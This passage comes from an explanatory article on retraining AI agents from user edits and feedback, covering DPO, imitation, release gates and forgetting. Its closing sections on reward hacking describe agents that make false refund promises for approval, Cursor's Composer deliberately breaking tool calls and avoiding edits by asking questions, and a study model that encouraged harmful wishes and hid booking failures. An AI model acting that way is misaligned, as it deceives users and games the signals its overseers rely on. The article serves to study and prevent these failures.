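The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If they were −1 and −4, the margin would still be 0.3 and the loss 0.554, but the edited reply would have only 37% of its original probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites many reports of DPO pushing the probabilities of both responses towards zero. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms this shift experimentally.

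Adding an imitation term helps to prevent this. Compared with the start of training, −ln π(y′ | x) falls by 2 in the first case and rises by 1 in the second, so the combined loss favours the first:

DPO loss + λ × imitation loss

The weight λ sets how much imitation matters.

### Why an edit can count as a preference

In ordinary preference data, a model writes two responses and a person picks one. With an edit, the model writes one response and a person revises it to produce the other, so the usual justification for DPO doesn't automatically apply.

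Misra and colleagues base their justification on the balance assumption from the previous section. In the example there, the ideal agent was nine times as likely to write $45 as $40, and people were nine times as likely to change $40 to $45 as the reverse.

Suppose also that the current agent writes the $40 reply three times as often as the $45 one. The shop's records will then contain 3 × 9 = 27 edits from $40 to $45 for every edit in the other direction. The ideal agent's odds of writing $45 instead of $40 are also 27 times the current agent's, at 9 to 1 compared with 1 to 3. The ratio of edits in the two directions therefore shows how the ideal agent differs from the current one. DPO's log-ratios measure this same difference, apart from the scaling by β.

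"Ideal" here means only that the agent has the best trade-off between low edit cost and closeness to the original model. If staff routinely leave wrong refunds unedited, this agent will write wrong refunds. The balance assumption is also untested on real editors.

### How much data each method needs

For each method, Misra and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of corrections needed to bring the error below a chosen level.

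With imitation, more corrections reduce the random error but cannot make up for edits that fall short of the best reply. The proof assumes that a person given any draft has at least a probability γ of writing the best reply. Editing then reduces the distance between the agent's behaviour and the ideal to at most 1 − γ of what it was. At most 20% of the distance remains if γ is 0.8, but up to 90% could remain if γ is 0.1, no matter how many corrections the shop collects.

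The shop can improve the model further by training on the edits, having people edit the new model's drafts, and training again. With γ = 0.1 and plenty of data, seven rounds would leave at most 48% of the original distance.

DPO has no such floor, because the edited reply only has to be better than the draft. But it needs more corrections if the records poorly cover the replies the trained model might write, or if training can move the model far from the reference model.

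The edit-cost method has no floor either, and its proof does not use the balance assumption. It needs more corrections when edit cost depends on the draft in a complicated way, or when the ideal agent relies on replies that the original agent rarely wrote. It looks most useful when a simple formula predicts edit cost well.

These bounds can't tell the shop which method will work best with, say, 5,000 corrections. That takes an experiment.

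### An experiment with simulated editors

Misra and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write summaries and emails based on articles from four domains. Each domain had its own style preferences, such as "second person narrative" and "brief". Another model, Qwen3 32B, played the user and edited each draft to fit the preferences for its domain. Llama was given neither the preferences nor the name of the domain, so it had to learn from the edits which style suited which kind of article.

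The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from a thorough editor, who applied every preference. They then collected the same numbers from a partial editor, who applied a random selection of the preferences each time. After training, each model answered 200 new requests, and the thorough editor always corrected the results. The table shows the average edit cost over three runs, with the columns giving the source of the training data:

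| Method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus imitation | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit over the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Partial edits hurt imitation badly on summaries, where imitation did barely better than no training. Suppose a reader wants summaries that are short, bulleted and in the second person. The partial editor might shorten one draft and add bullets to another. A model that copies these versions learns to satisfy some of the preferences some of the time, and the thorough editor then has to fix the rest. DPO is less affected because each edit still brings the draft closer to what the reader wants.

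With the thorough editor's summaries, though, DPO did worse than no training. An average edit cost above 1 also means at least some of the corrected summaries were longer than the drafts. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Trying many training settings didn't solve this, so the researchers cut off every method's output once it had repeated itself for 200 characters.

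A fall in the probability of both responses could explain the repetition, since the lost probability must shift to other outputs. The researchers did not test this. The combined loss did far better than DPO on summaries, which fits the explanation, but the model trained with it still tended to repeat text, so the imitation term did not fully solve the problem.

On the partial editor's emails, the combined loss was also no better than no training, and DPO alone was the best method. Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the wrong λ. They picked the value that best predicted held-out edits, which may not be the value that leads to the least editing in use.

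The bandit uses the upper-confidence-bound rule described earlier to pick among the three trained models based on live edit costs, so no method has to be chosen in advance. Its largest shortfall against the best method in each setting was 0.159, the smallest of any method. The combined loss was effectively tied at 0.161, since the bandit's figure had a margin of error of 0.04. The averages in the table suggest a clearer lead, but some of the bandit's results had margins of more than 0.1. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the editor at test time, the shortfalls were 0.086 for the bandit and 0.096 for the combined loss, a difference again within the margin of error.

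The combined loss is the simpler starting point for the refund shop, because the bandit requires training and running three models. The shop should still compare the combined loss with plain DPO and the untrained model on requests kept out of training.

Misra and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on edit cost, because they found it hard to implement. Their experiment also provides little evidence about factual corrections, since all the hidden preferences concerned style. The model trained with the combined loss learned the styles but sometimes applied them to the wrong articles. For example, it used a question-and-answer format for a reader who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and ordinary prose for a reader who wanted questions and answers.

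### Learning from small edits

DPO's main weakness is that training can lower the probability of preferred responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several studies attribute this to pairs whose two responses are very similar. Training on staff edits may make the problem worse, because they usually leave most of a draft unchanged.

One remedy is to apply DPO only to the words that changed. For the torn jacket, the loss would compare "45" and ", including postage" with "40", and leave out the rest of the reply. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues, 2026) combines this with an imitation term on correct answers the model wrote by itself. In the refund shop, these would be drafts the auditor approved.

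Deshmukh and colleagues trained two small models on problems in mathematics, code, science and tool use that each model had failed in all 16 attempts. Another model corrected each failed answer with the smallest possible change, and the researchers collected new corrections during training. When they replaced these corrections with standard solutions written without reference to the model's attempt, a score for how well the model kept its existing abilities fell from 0.916 to 0.744.

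A small edit stays close to *on-policy data* (text that the current version of the model wrote itself), so the model has to change less to learn from it. The researchers prove a bound on the model's errors that grows in proportion to the answer's length when the edits are minimal, and to the square of the length when a new answer replaces the old one entirely. This matches the difference between DAgger and simple imitation in robotics.

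It also suggests that staff should correct a draft where possible instead of writing a new reply. The evidence is indirect, because a model made the corrections and a program could check the answers, which is often not possible with replies to customers.

### Imitation with real users

The largest live test among these studies used imitation alone. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that suggests code to developers at Tencent Cloud as they type. More than 10,000 people used it each day, making an average of 273 requests each.

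The training target was the code that a developer left in place, whether or not they had accepted the suggestion. The system recorded the text before and after the cursor, then waited until the developer moved elsewhere or changed that text. It then took the text between those two passages as y′. A second model cut this down to the next logical piece of code, and further checks removed invalid code and passwords. The researchers also included cases where the right response was to suggest nothing, at a ratio of about one to ten. When they used too many of these, the model became less likely to suggest anything.

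Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team also improved its extraction, filtering and mix of training data during this time, so the increase reflects the whole system and not imitation alone. The method also worked outside the company, where users accepted 37.6% of suggestions from the new model, compared with 25.0% from one trained on conventional data.

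Dong and colleagues did not compare imitation with DPO, so their results do not show which would have worked better. They also warn that a developer's final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack. Imitation teaches the model to write the hack, and a higher acceptance rate would not reveal the problem. (A later section covers live training at Cursor, another maker of programming tools.)

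### When the preferred reply scores worse on another measure

An edit can improve a reply overall but make it worse in one respect, such as when staff add a friendly explanation that makes the reply longer than the shop would like. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, study such "conflict pairs", in which the preferred response scores worse on a separate measure. The Airbnb pilot may have had this problem, since training on preferred replies raised helpfulness but lowered citation correctness.

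Liu and Yan use "constraint drift" for a rise in the cost on the second measure during training. This is a side effect of training, unlike the drift in requests, rules and tools that the rest of the loop is meant to detect. They show that, for small updates, conflict pairs tend to raise the cost and the other pairs tend to lower it. An operator can estimate the balance before training:

ratio = total cost reduction in the other pairs / total cost increase in the conflict pairs

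Suppose the shop has 1,000 edits and measures edit cost in words. Staff lengthened 600 drafts by an average of 10 words and shortened the other 400 by an average of 9. The ratio is (400 × 9)/(600 × 10) = 0.6. Because this is below 1, DPO will probably make the agent's replies longer. If staff had shortened the 400 drafts by an average of 20 words, the ratio would be 1.33, and the shop could use ordinary DPO even though most of its pairs were in conflict.

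Removing the conflict pairs, the obvious solution, discards much of what people prefer. Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5 7B on five datasets with many such pairs. In the table, "preference gain kept" compares the gain from training without conflict pairs to the gain from training on the full datasets. The gain is how much training raises the probability the model gives to the preferred response in each pair, relative to the other response.

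| Dataset | Second measure | Before training | All pairs | Without conflict pairs | Preference gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Length in characters | 1,227 | 1,247 | 1,182 | 31% |
| GSM8K | Wrong answers | 36.3% | 42.2% | 22.5% | 7% |
| ARC | Wrong answers | 52.5% | 54.4% | 40.9% | 37% |
| Math-Calc | Wrong answers | 36.3% | 38.9% | 22.7% | 41% |
| TL;DR | Length in characters | 126.5 | 127.5 | 121.4 | None (worse than before training) |

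The datasets differ in what "preferred" means. People chose the preferred summaries in TL;DR, but in GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the preferred answer was the one with the more detailed explanation. That answer was wrong in 71% of pairs, so losing most of the preference gain on GSM8K would be a good trade-off for anyone who mainly wants correct answers.

These figures come from the probabilities the model gave to the two existing responses in each training pair. They do not measure the length or accuracy of new text, so an operator should check those separately.

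Liu and Yan's method, CoDPO, keeps the conflict pairs but gives less weight to the severe ones. It sets their average weight equal to the ratio above, then adjusts the DPO margin during training if the cost is still rising. In the main comparison, CoDPO learned preferences better than plain DPO on all four datasets. Its effect on the second measure is less clear. On GSM8K, it raised the rate of wrong answers by 8.2 percentage points. Liu and Yan report the increase under plain DPO as 12.9 points in one table and 5.9 in another, so CoDPO could be better or worse than plain DPO here. The figures for ARC and Math-Calc have the same problem.

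The refund shop's decision can depend on whether the second measure is a firm rule or a matter of degree. If an edit makes a reply friendlier but promises a refund that breaks the policy, the shop should leave the edit out, because the preferred version is wrong. If the edit only makes the reply somewhat longer, the shop should probably keep it and then check the length of the trained model's replies.

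### Writing preferences down

An operator can also use corrections without changing the model's weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), a language model writes a description of the preference behind a user's past edits. The method, CIPHER, retrieves descriptions from past cases similar to the new request, combines them and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and change the description. CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user. Misra and colleagues adapted their summary and email tests from this study.

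DoubleAgents, the seminar-organising system from the previous section, supplements its written policies and templates with "stop hooks", which determine when it asks a person. In one example, a speaker asks to present over Zoom and no policy covers this, so the system asks the organiser. The organiser's answer becomes a new policy, so the system can handle the next such request without asking.

Long and colleagues tested the system with 10 people over two days, using simulated speakers. Participants' average rating of the effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 on a seven-point scale, and several said the system had picked up their style. The study had no comparison group, so the lower ratings may reflect people getting used to the system. Two organisers also used it for three real events with a total of 27 invited speakers, approving each action themselves. Both found it useful, but real speakers still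 did things the simulations had not prepared it for.

A stored preference helps only if the system finds it at the right time. In 30 test scenarios, DoubleAgents chose policies with an F1 score of 0.27 when it searched with the raw details of speakers and dates, and 0.70 when the researchers gave it a summary of the situation to search with. A score of 1 would mean that it found every relevant policy and no irrelevant ones.

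Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, compared stored rules with training on the same feedback. They used Qwen3 8B and a benchmark in which a simulated user responds to the model's answers. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Short request, long answer | Short request, short answer |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| Rules retrieved into the prompt | 71.5 | 67.7 |
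| Imitation | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| DPO | 70.4 | 72.9 |
| UNO | 77.1 | 76.3 |

The retrieved rules made the model worse on both tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that rules from one request often did not suit another that only looked similar. Training was not a safe default either, because imitation and DPO also made the model worse at long answers.

The UNO method groups similar requests and corrections, then checks how closely the users' feedback matches what the model would have predicted. Where the match is close, it trains a small add-on to the model, using DPO plus imitation, and keeps the add-on only if it beats the original model in a test. Otherwise, it trains a critic that suggests improvements to the model's first draft. The extra drafting made answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

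This comparison pooled feedback about many subjects, which is a hard case for retrieval. A shop with one refund policy has an easier problem, because a rule like "Refund postage on damaged goods" is short and applies to a clearly defined set of requests. The shop can add the rule to the prompt even if it rents its model and cannot train it. Training is more useful for things that staff do consistently but find hard to put into words, such as how to apologise to an angry customer.

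Rules are also easier to reverse than training. If the shop goes back to a 30-day refund window, a model trained on hundreds of replies mentioning 14 days may keep writing "14 days" until the shop retrains it.

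## Testing and releasing retrained agents

A retrained model can be worse than the one it replaces, as happened in some of the experiments with DPO and imitation, so an operator has to test each new version before customers depend on it. Cursor, which makes programming tools, has trained models on its users' reactions and released new versions several times a day.

### Tab: learning from accepted suggestions

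Cursor's Tab model predicts a developer's next edit, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They use developers' responses for reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is:

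0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing no suggestion when p is below 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487, so developers would face fewer interruptions.

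### Why the training data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a *policy gradient* method, which changes the model's weights in the direction that raises the average reward:

gradient of average reward = E[R ∇ ln π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction to change the weights in to make that action more likely. The update makes actions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

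The average, E, must be taken over the current model's own actions, so the method needs on-policy data. Suppose the old version showed suggestion A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and an update changes these shares to 20% and 80%. Of 1,000 records from the old version, only 100 concern B, which is now the main suggestion. Cursor could compensate by counting each B result eight times (0.8/0.1), but a few unusual results would then have a large effect on the average.

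Cursor instead releases each version quickly and collects new data from it. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote about Tab. The refund shop gets too few requests to do the same. It receives 1,000 a day, and Tab receives that many in about a quarter of a second. The shop would do better to save up corrections and retrain about once a month.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

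In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks:

1. Cursor's software records how developers respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training program updates all of the model's weights.
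4. Cursor runs the new version on several sets of tests, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real software work.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data are on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would also make it easier to train a behaviour past the point where it helps.

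Cursor uses live sessions because users are much harder to simulate than computers. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that the model can also sometimes tell that a simulated computer is fake, and behaves differently in training than in live use. A model that passes tests in a simulated environment might therefore behave differently with customers.

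Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no error bars or sample size, but Cursor has so many users that chance is probably not the main concern. If developers had kept 80% of the old version's edits, a relative rise of 2.28% would mean they kept 81.8% of the new version's, and about 4,000 independent edits per version would make that difference statistically significant. More seriously, these measures closely resemble the reactions that Cursor trains on, so they aren't an independent check of quality. Faster responses could also have reduced complaints even if the code was no better. Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward,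 as the next section describes.

The Composer 1.5 results may not reflect how Cursor's models are trained today. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes further general training on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 started from the same model, but Cursor used harder tasks and new training methods. In August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November.

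### A release gate for the refund shop

Suppose the refund shop has retrained its agent on three months of corrections. Its release gate could have five steps, with the cheapest and safest tests first:

1. Run the old and new versions on a fixed set of old cases. The new version must not do worse by more than a small margin, and it must pass every case where a mistake would be serious, such as sending one customer's details to another.
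2. Run both versions on recent corrections that the shop kept out of training. The new version should do clearly better.
3. Run the new version in *shadow*, which means that it drafts replies to live requests but nobody sends them. The auditor checks a random sample.
4. Let the new version serve a random 5% of customers, and audit all of its roughly 50 drafts a day.
5. Return those customers to the old version automatically if the new one does too badly. Otherwise, raise its share in stages.

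In the first step, the shop should compare each new version with the launch version as well as the previous one. Suppose the test allowed a drop of up to two percentage points in accuracy, and every monthly update lowered accuracy by one. Each update would pass if compared only with the previous version, but after a year accuracy would be 12 points lower.

Shadow running tests the new version on real requests without risk to customers, as long as the shop blocks tools that send messages or pay refunds. But it can't show how a conversation would have continued, because the customer never sees the new version's replies, such as a request for a photo.

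*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a system that finds past fixes for a programming agent. A fixed rule chooses which fix to show, while a bandit scores the same options in shadow. The bandit can enter a small live trial only if a cautious estimate from the logs suggests it would do well. On 200 test cases, the system made the expected decision 80% of the time with or without the bandit running in shadow, and Iscan concluded that the evidence did not support live use. Estimates from such logs are inherently limited because the fixed rule always shows its first choice, so the logs contain little evidence about options that only the bandit would have chosen.

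A live trial avoids this problem because customers respond to the new version directly. The shop should randomly assign each customer to one version and keep them on it, so that nobody gets replies from both in the same conversation. It can monitor the trial with the plain e-process described earlier, which would detect a doubled defect rate in four to five days on average.

Detecting rare failures takes a longer trial. If the auditor finds no serious failures in 250 drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the new version would produce 12 serious failures a day if it served every customer, which is a good reason to move to 25% of customers before 100%.

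Commercial tools now cover parts of this process. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a product that compares versions of an agent on live traffic. In September 2026, Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* announced a Cursor bot that monitors a software change after release, flags declines and acts to restore a healthy state.

### Forgetting, and how to limit it

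The first step includes old cases mainly to detect *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new tasks makes a model worse at old ones. The same weights affect many kinds of reply, so teaching the refund agent about split payments can change how it handles late parcels. If the new training data include no cases about late parcels, the training loss will not show that the agent has become worse at handling them.

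There are two common remedies. *Replay* mixes stored examples of earlier work into the new data. The other is a penalty for moving away from the old model, often based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With both, the training program minimises:

loss on new cases + μ × loss on replayed cases + λ × KL(old model ‖ new model)

The weights μ and λ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Suppose the old model approves a certain kind of refund 90% of the time. If the new model approves it 85% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.011. At 60%, it is 0.226, or about 21 times as large. The penalty therefore allows small changes but strongly discourages large ones.

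Both remedies can also preserve mistakes. If the shop replays replies from before its policy change, it will train the agent to go back to offering refunds for 30 days. It should remove or correct those examples, and use a weaker penalty where the right answer has changed.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found damage that an accuracy test would have missed. They trained Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, to choose from numbered options. Its accuracy was about 80% whether or not they trained it with a KL penalty. But when the model wrote its choice as text, it kept writing after the option number in 85 of 100 replies if trained without the penalty, and in none if trained with it. The shop's old cases should therefore cover tone, length and format as well as refund decisions.

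### SHIFT-JEV: accepting only updates that help

SHIFT-JEV, published in October 2026, updates models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the right department for a support ticket. When labelled cases of a new kind arrive, it works as follows:

1. It measures how different the new cases are and how badly the current model handles them.
2. It trains a copy of the model on the new cases and on replayed old ones. For the largest shifts, the KL penalty falls to 22% of its normal weight, so the model can change more.
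3. Halfway through, it tests the copy on 80 new cases kept out of training. It stops if there was no clear shift and the copy fixes no more answers than it breaks.
4. It tests the half-trained and fully trained copies against the current model. A copy passes if it improves significantly on the new cases and loses no more than 5 percentage points on stored old cases.
5. It deploys the copy with the best combined accuracy on old and new cases, or keeps the current model if neither passes.

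The abstract says the gate requires no loss on earlier conditions, but the rule allows a loss of up to 5 points. The check is also coarse because it started with only 40 stored cases, so a copy could get two more of them wrong and still pass.

Saeed and colleagues tested the method on four successive batches of data: bank customers' questions, more of the original kind of task, financial news posts, and requests that sometimes fitted none of the listed options. The second batch was a control, because the model had nothing new to learn from it. They ran the sequence three times for each of two models.

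On the 0.6B model, SHIFT-JEV reached an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 66.3% to 68.1% for five other training methods. It accepted all the useful updates and rejected the control every time. Saeed and colleagues then changed one part at a time to see what mattered:

| Change to SHIFT-JEV | Fall in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Accept every update | 1.2 |
| Remove the KL penalty and a similar penalty on replayed cases | 1.6 |
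| Choose correctly answered cases for replay at random | 2.4 |
| Keep the KL penalty's weight fixed | 3.3 |
| Use an older gate that looks for a decline | 4.6 |
| Remove replay | 4.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the training method. The gate contributed little to average accuracy but was more useful for preventing losses on earlier tasks. With the gate, accuracy on those tasks ended 2.1 points above its previous best on average, compared with 1.6 points below when the system accepted every update. A simpler method that used replay without the other parts did no better than ordinary training on the new data (66.7% for both).

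The older gate allowed an update only if the current model had got worse. It skipped the last batch in all three runs because accuracy there hadn't fallen, even though training could raise it. Final accuracy on that batch was 78.2% with the older gate and 88.3% with the new one. A release gate should therefore test whether the new version is better than the current one, even if no alarm has gone off.

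On a stronger model with 4 billion parameters, the gate was too strict. It rejected the update for financial news in all three runs, although accuracy on the test cases had risen by 2.5 to 7.5 points. SHIFT-JEV's final average accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 80.3% to 81.2% for the other methods, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

The problem was the small number of test cases. Suppose that on 80 cases, an update fixes 11 answers and breaks 5, a gain of 7.5 points. If the updated model were no better than the old one, each of the 16 changed answers would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. The chance of at least 11 fixes would then be 10.5%, just above the gate's limit of 10%. With 320 cases and the same proportions, the update would fix 44 answers and break 20, and the chance of at least 44 fixes would be about 0.2%. As agents improve, the remaining gains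 get smaller, so the shop will need larger test sets to confirm them.

The 10% limit also lets some useless updates through. It applies to each copy separately, so the chance of accepting at least one of two useless copies could be as high as 20%. This matters more for a company that updates its model every few hours and so makes about 1,750 such decisions a year.

Retraining can also disrupt the rules for handing cases to people. SHIFT-JEV answers only when its estimated risk of error is low enough, and it sets a new limit for each kind of task after an update. In one run on the smaller model, the target was an error rate of at most 10% on the original tasks, but the actual rate was 11.6%. SHIFT-JEV also declined every bank question, although training had tripled accuracy on them to 56%. Saeed and colleagues call limits based on 160 cases fragile. The refund shop should recheck any confidence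 threshold after retraining, even if accuracy has improved.

These results come from small models that choose between listed answers, not from agents that write replies and use tools. There were also only three runs per model. Saeed and colleagues had revised the design after earlier versions failed on the same benchmark, so the design may do less well on other tasks.

### How far operators trust automated gates

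In August 2026, VentureBeat surveyed its readers and panel members about letting changes go live based on automated tests alone. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 32% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents already allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building systems to allow it within a year. Together, these two groups fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

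The size of the fall is doubtful. The August survey's 140 respondents chose to take part and were not the same group as in July. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% between the surveys, and such a large change in one month suggests that the groups differed. But support for unreviewed changes also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share of the August group doesn't explain the result.

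Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. This doesn't mean that 61% of releases failed, because a company with one failure in 100 releases counts the same as a company with ten. Still, these failures show why an agent that passes the first two steps of a gate shouldn't go straight to full release.

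### Rules for systems that change after approval

Some operators also need a regulator's permission, or a new formal assessment, before they change an agent. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification".

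For systems that continue to learn after release, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The Act takes effect in stages, so providers need to check which duties already apply. An ordinary refund agent would not normally count as high-risk.

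The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. FDA guidance on devices that use AI asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
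- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks

Both arrangements suit planned retraining better than open-ended learning. A company could describe in advance how it will retrain a model each month for the same purpose, which tests the model must pass, and when it will restore the old version. It would be much harder to describe in advance what a model might learn from its users' reactions every five hours.

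## How agents learn to exploit the feedback they are trained on

A model trained on its users' reactions, as Cursor's models were, can raise its score either by doing better work or by getting good reactions to work that has not improved or has become worse. Researchers call the second *reward hacking*.

The refund shop's agent can learn to exploit customer feedback because a "thumbs up" records only that the customer liked the reply at that moment, judging by what they could see. The shop wants replies that are honest, polite and correct under its policy. Customers usually like such replies. But a customer who asks for a refund on day 20 of a 14-day window will probably dislike even a perfect refusal, and will be delighted by a promise of money that the shop won't pay.

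### How training widens the gap

Suppose the agent answers such customers in three ways:

| Reply | Share before training | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 69% | 10% |
| Refusal with a clear explanation and store credit | 30% | 30% |
| False promise of a refund | 1% | 90% |

The shop then uses reinforcement learning to raise the thumbs-up rate, with the same penalty for moving away from the original model as in the edit-cost method. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the new share of each reply is proportional to:

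old share × e^(R/β)

Here R is the reply's thumbs-up rate and β is the weight of the penalty. A smaller β means stronger optimisation:

| Penalty weight, β | Thumbs-up rate | Clear explanations | False promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17% | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 38% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 39% | 40% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 7% | 91% |

Light training mostly has the effect the shop wants, because the agent explains itself more often. With stronger training, the agent makes false promises instead of giving explanations. The thumbs-up rate rises with each row of the table, so a shop that chose by that rate alone would pick the worst of the four models.

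*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that sustained optimisation leads agents to exploit any imperfect measure, and that no single fix will end the problem. A good reward must require few resources, reflect what people want and be hard to game. The paper finds that most existing methods meet only two of these three requirements. A reward that works today may also stop working once the model is good enough to find its gaps.

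### Composer's broken calls and needless questions

Composer, Cursor's programming agent, found two gaps in the feedback it was trained on. One involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally left examples with invalid calls out of the training data, and Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success receives a reward of 1 and a failure receives −1. An attempt with probability p of success then has an average reward of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. A broken call received 0, so it was the better choice whenever a real attempt was more likely to fail than succeed. Training could make broken calls more common without rewarding them directly, because each penalised failure made real attempts less likely and shifted probability to the alternatives, including broken calls, which were never penalised.

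Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1 like any other failure, an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward.

The second exploit was harder to recognise because it involved asking questions, which is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the developer a question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favoured editing over asking, even when the request was clear. The rate of editing fell steeply and would have kept falling, but Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

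Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula. One simple option would be a penalty for each question. With the rewards above and a penalty of 0.4, the agent gains by asking only when p is below 30%. Cursor's Tab model has a similar incentive to stay silent, but a developer who has asked an agent to fix a bug expects an attempt.

### Cursor's case for real users

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a loophole, but they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", and developers can in effect treat each exploit as a bug report.

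Composer's history supports only part of this. Developers could presumably see when it botched a tool call or asked a pointless question, but their annoyance did not correct this behavior, because the reward left those cases out. Engineers had to find the fault and rewrite the reward.

An experiment in *The Verification Horizon* provides better support. The Qwen team collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company had used a coding assistant, and a language model labelled the engineers' reactions. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team then trained one model to imitate the sessions and another to favour responses that drew approval and avoid those that drew complaints. The second model solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 54.2% for the first. Automated tests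 decide that score, so the gain can't be explained by the model merely getting better at pleasing people.

These users were experts, though, and could check whether the code worked. The team also trained on recorded sessions, so the model could not try new ways of winning approval during training. The team warns against training a separate reward model on such feedback and optimising against it at scale, because a stronger model will tend to exploit the difference between the reward model and what users want.

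### When the user cannot see the failure

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of what can go wrong. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on conversations in which another language model played the users and rated the results. In each round, they retrained the model using the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. They used KTO, which is similar to DPO but learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up data.

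They tried four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip, table or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
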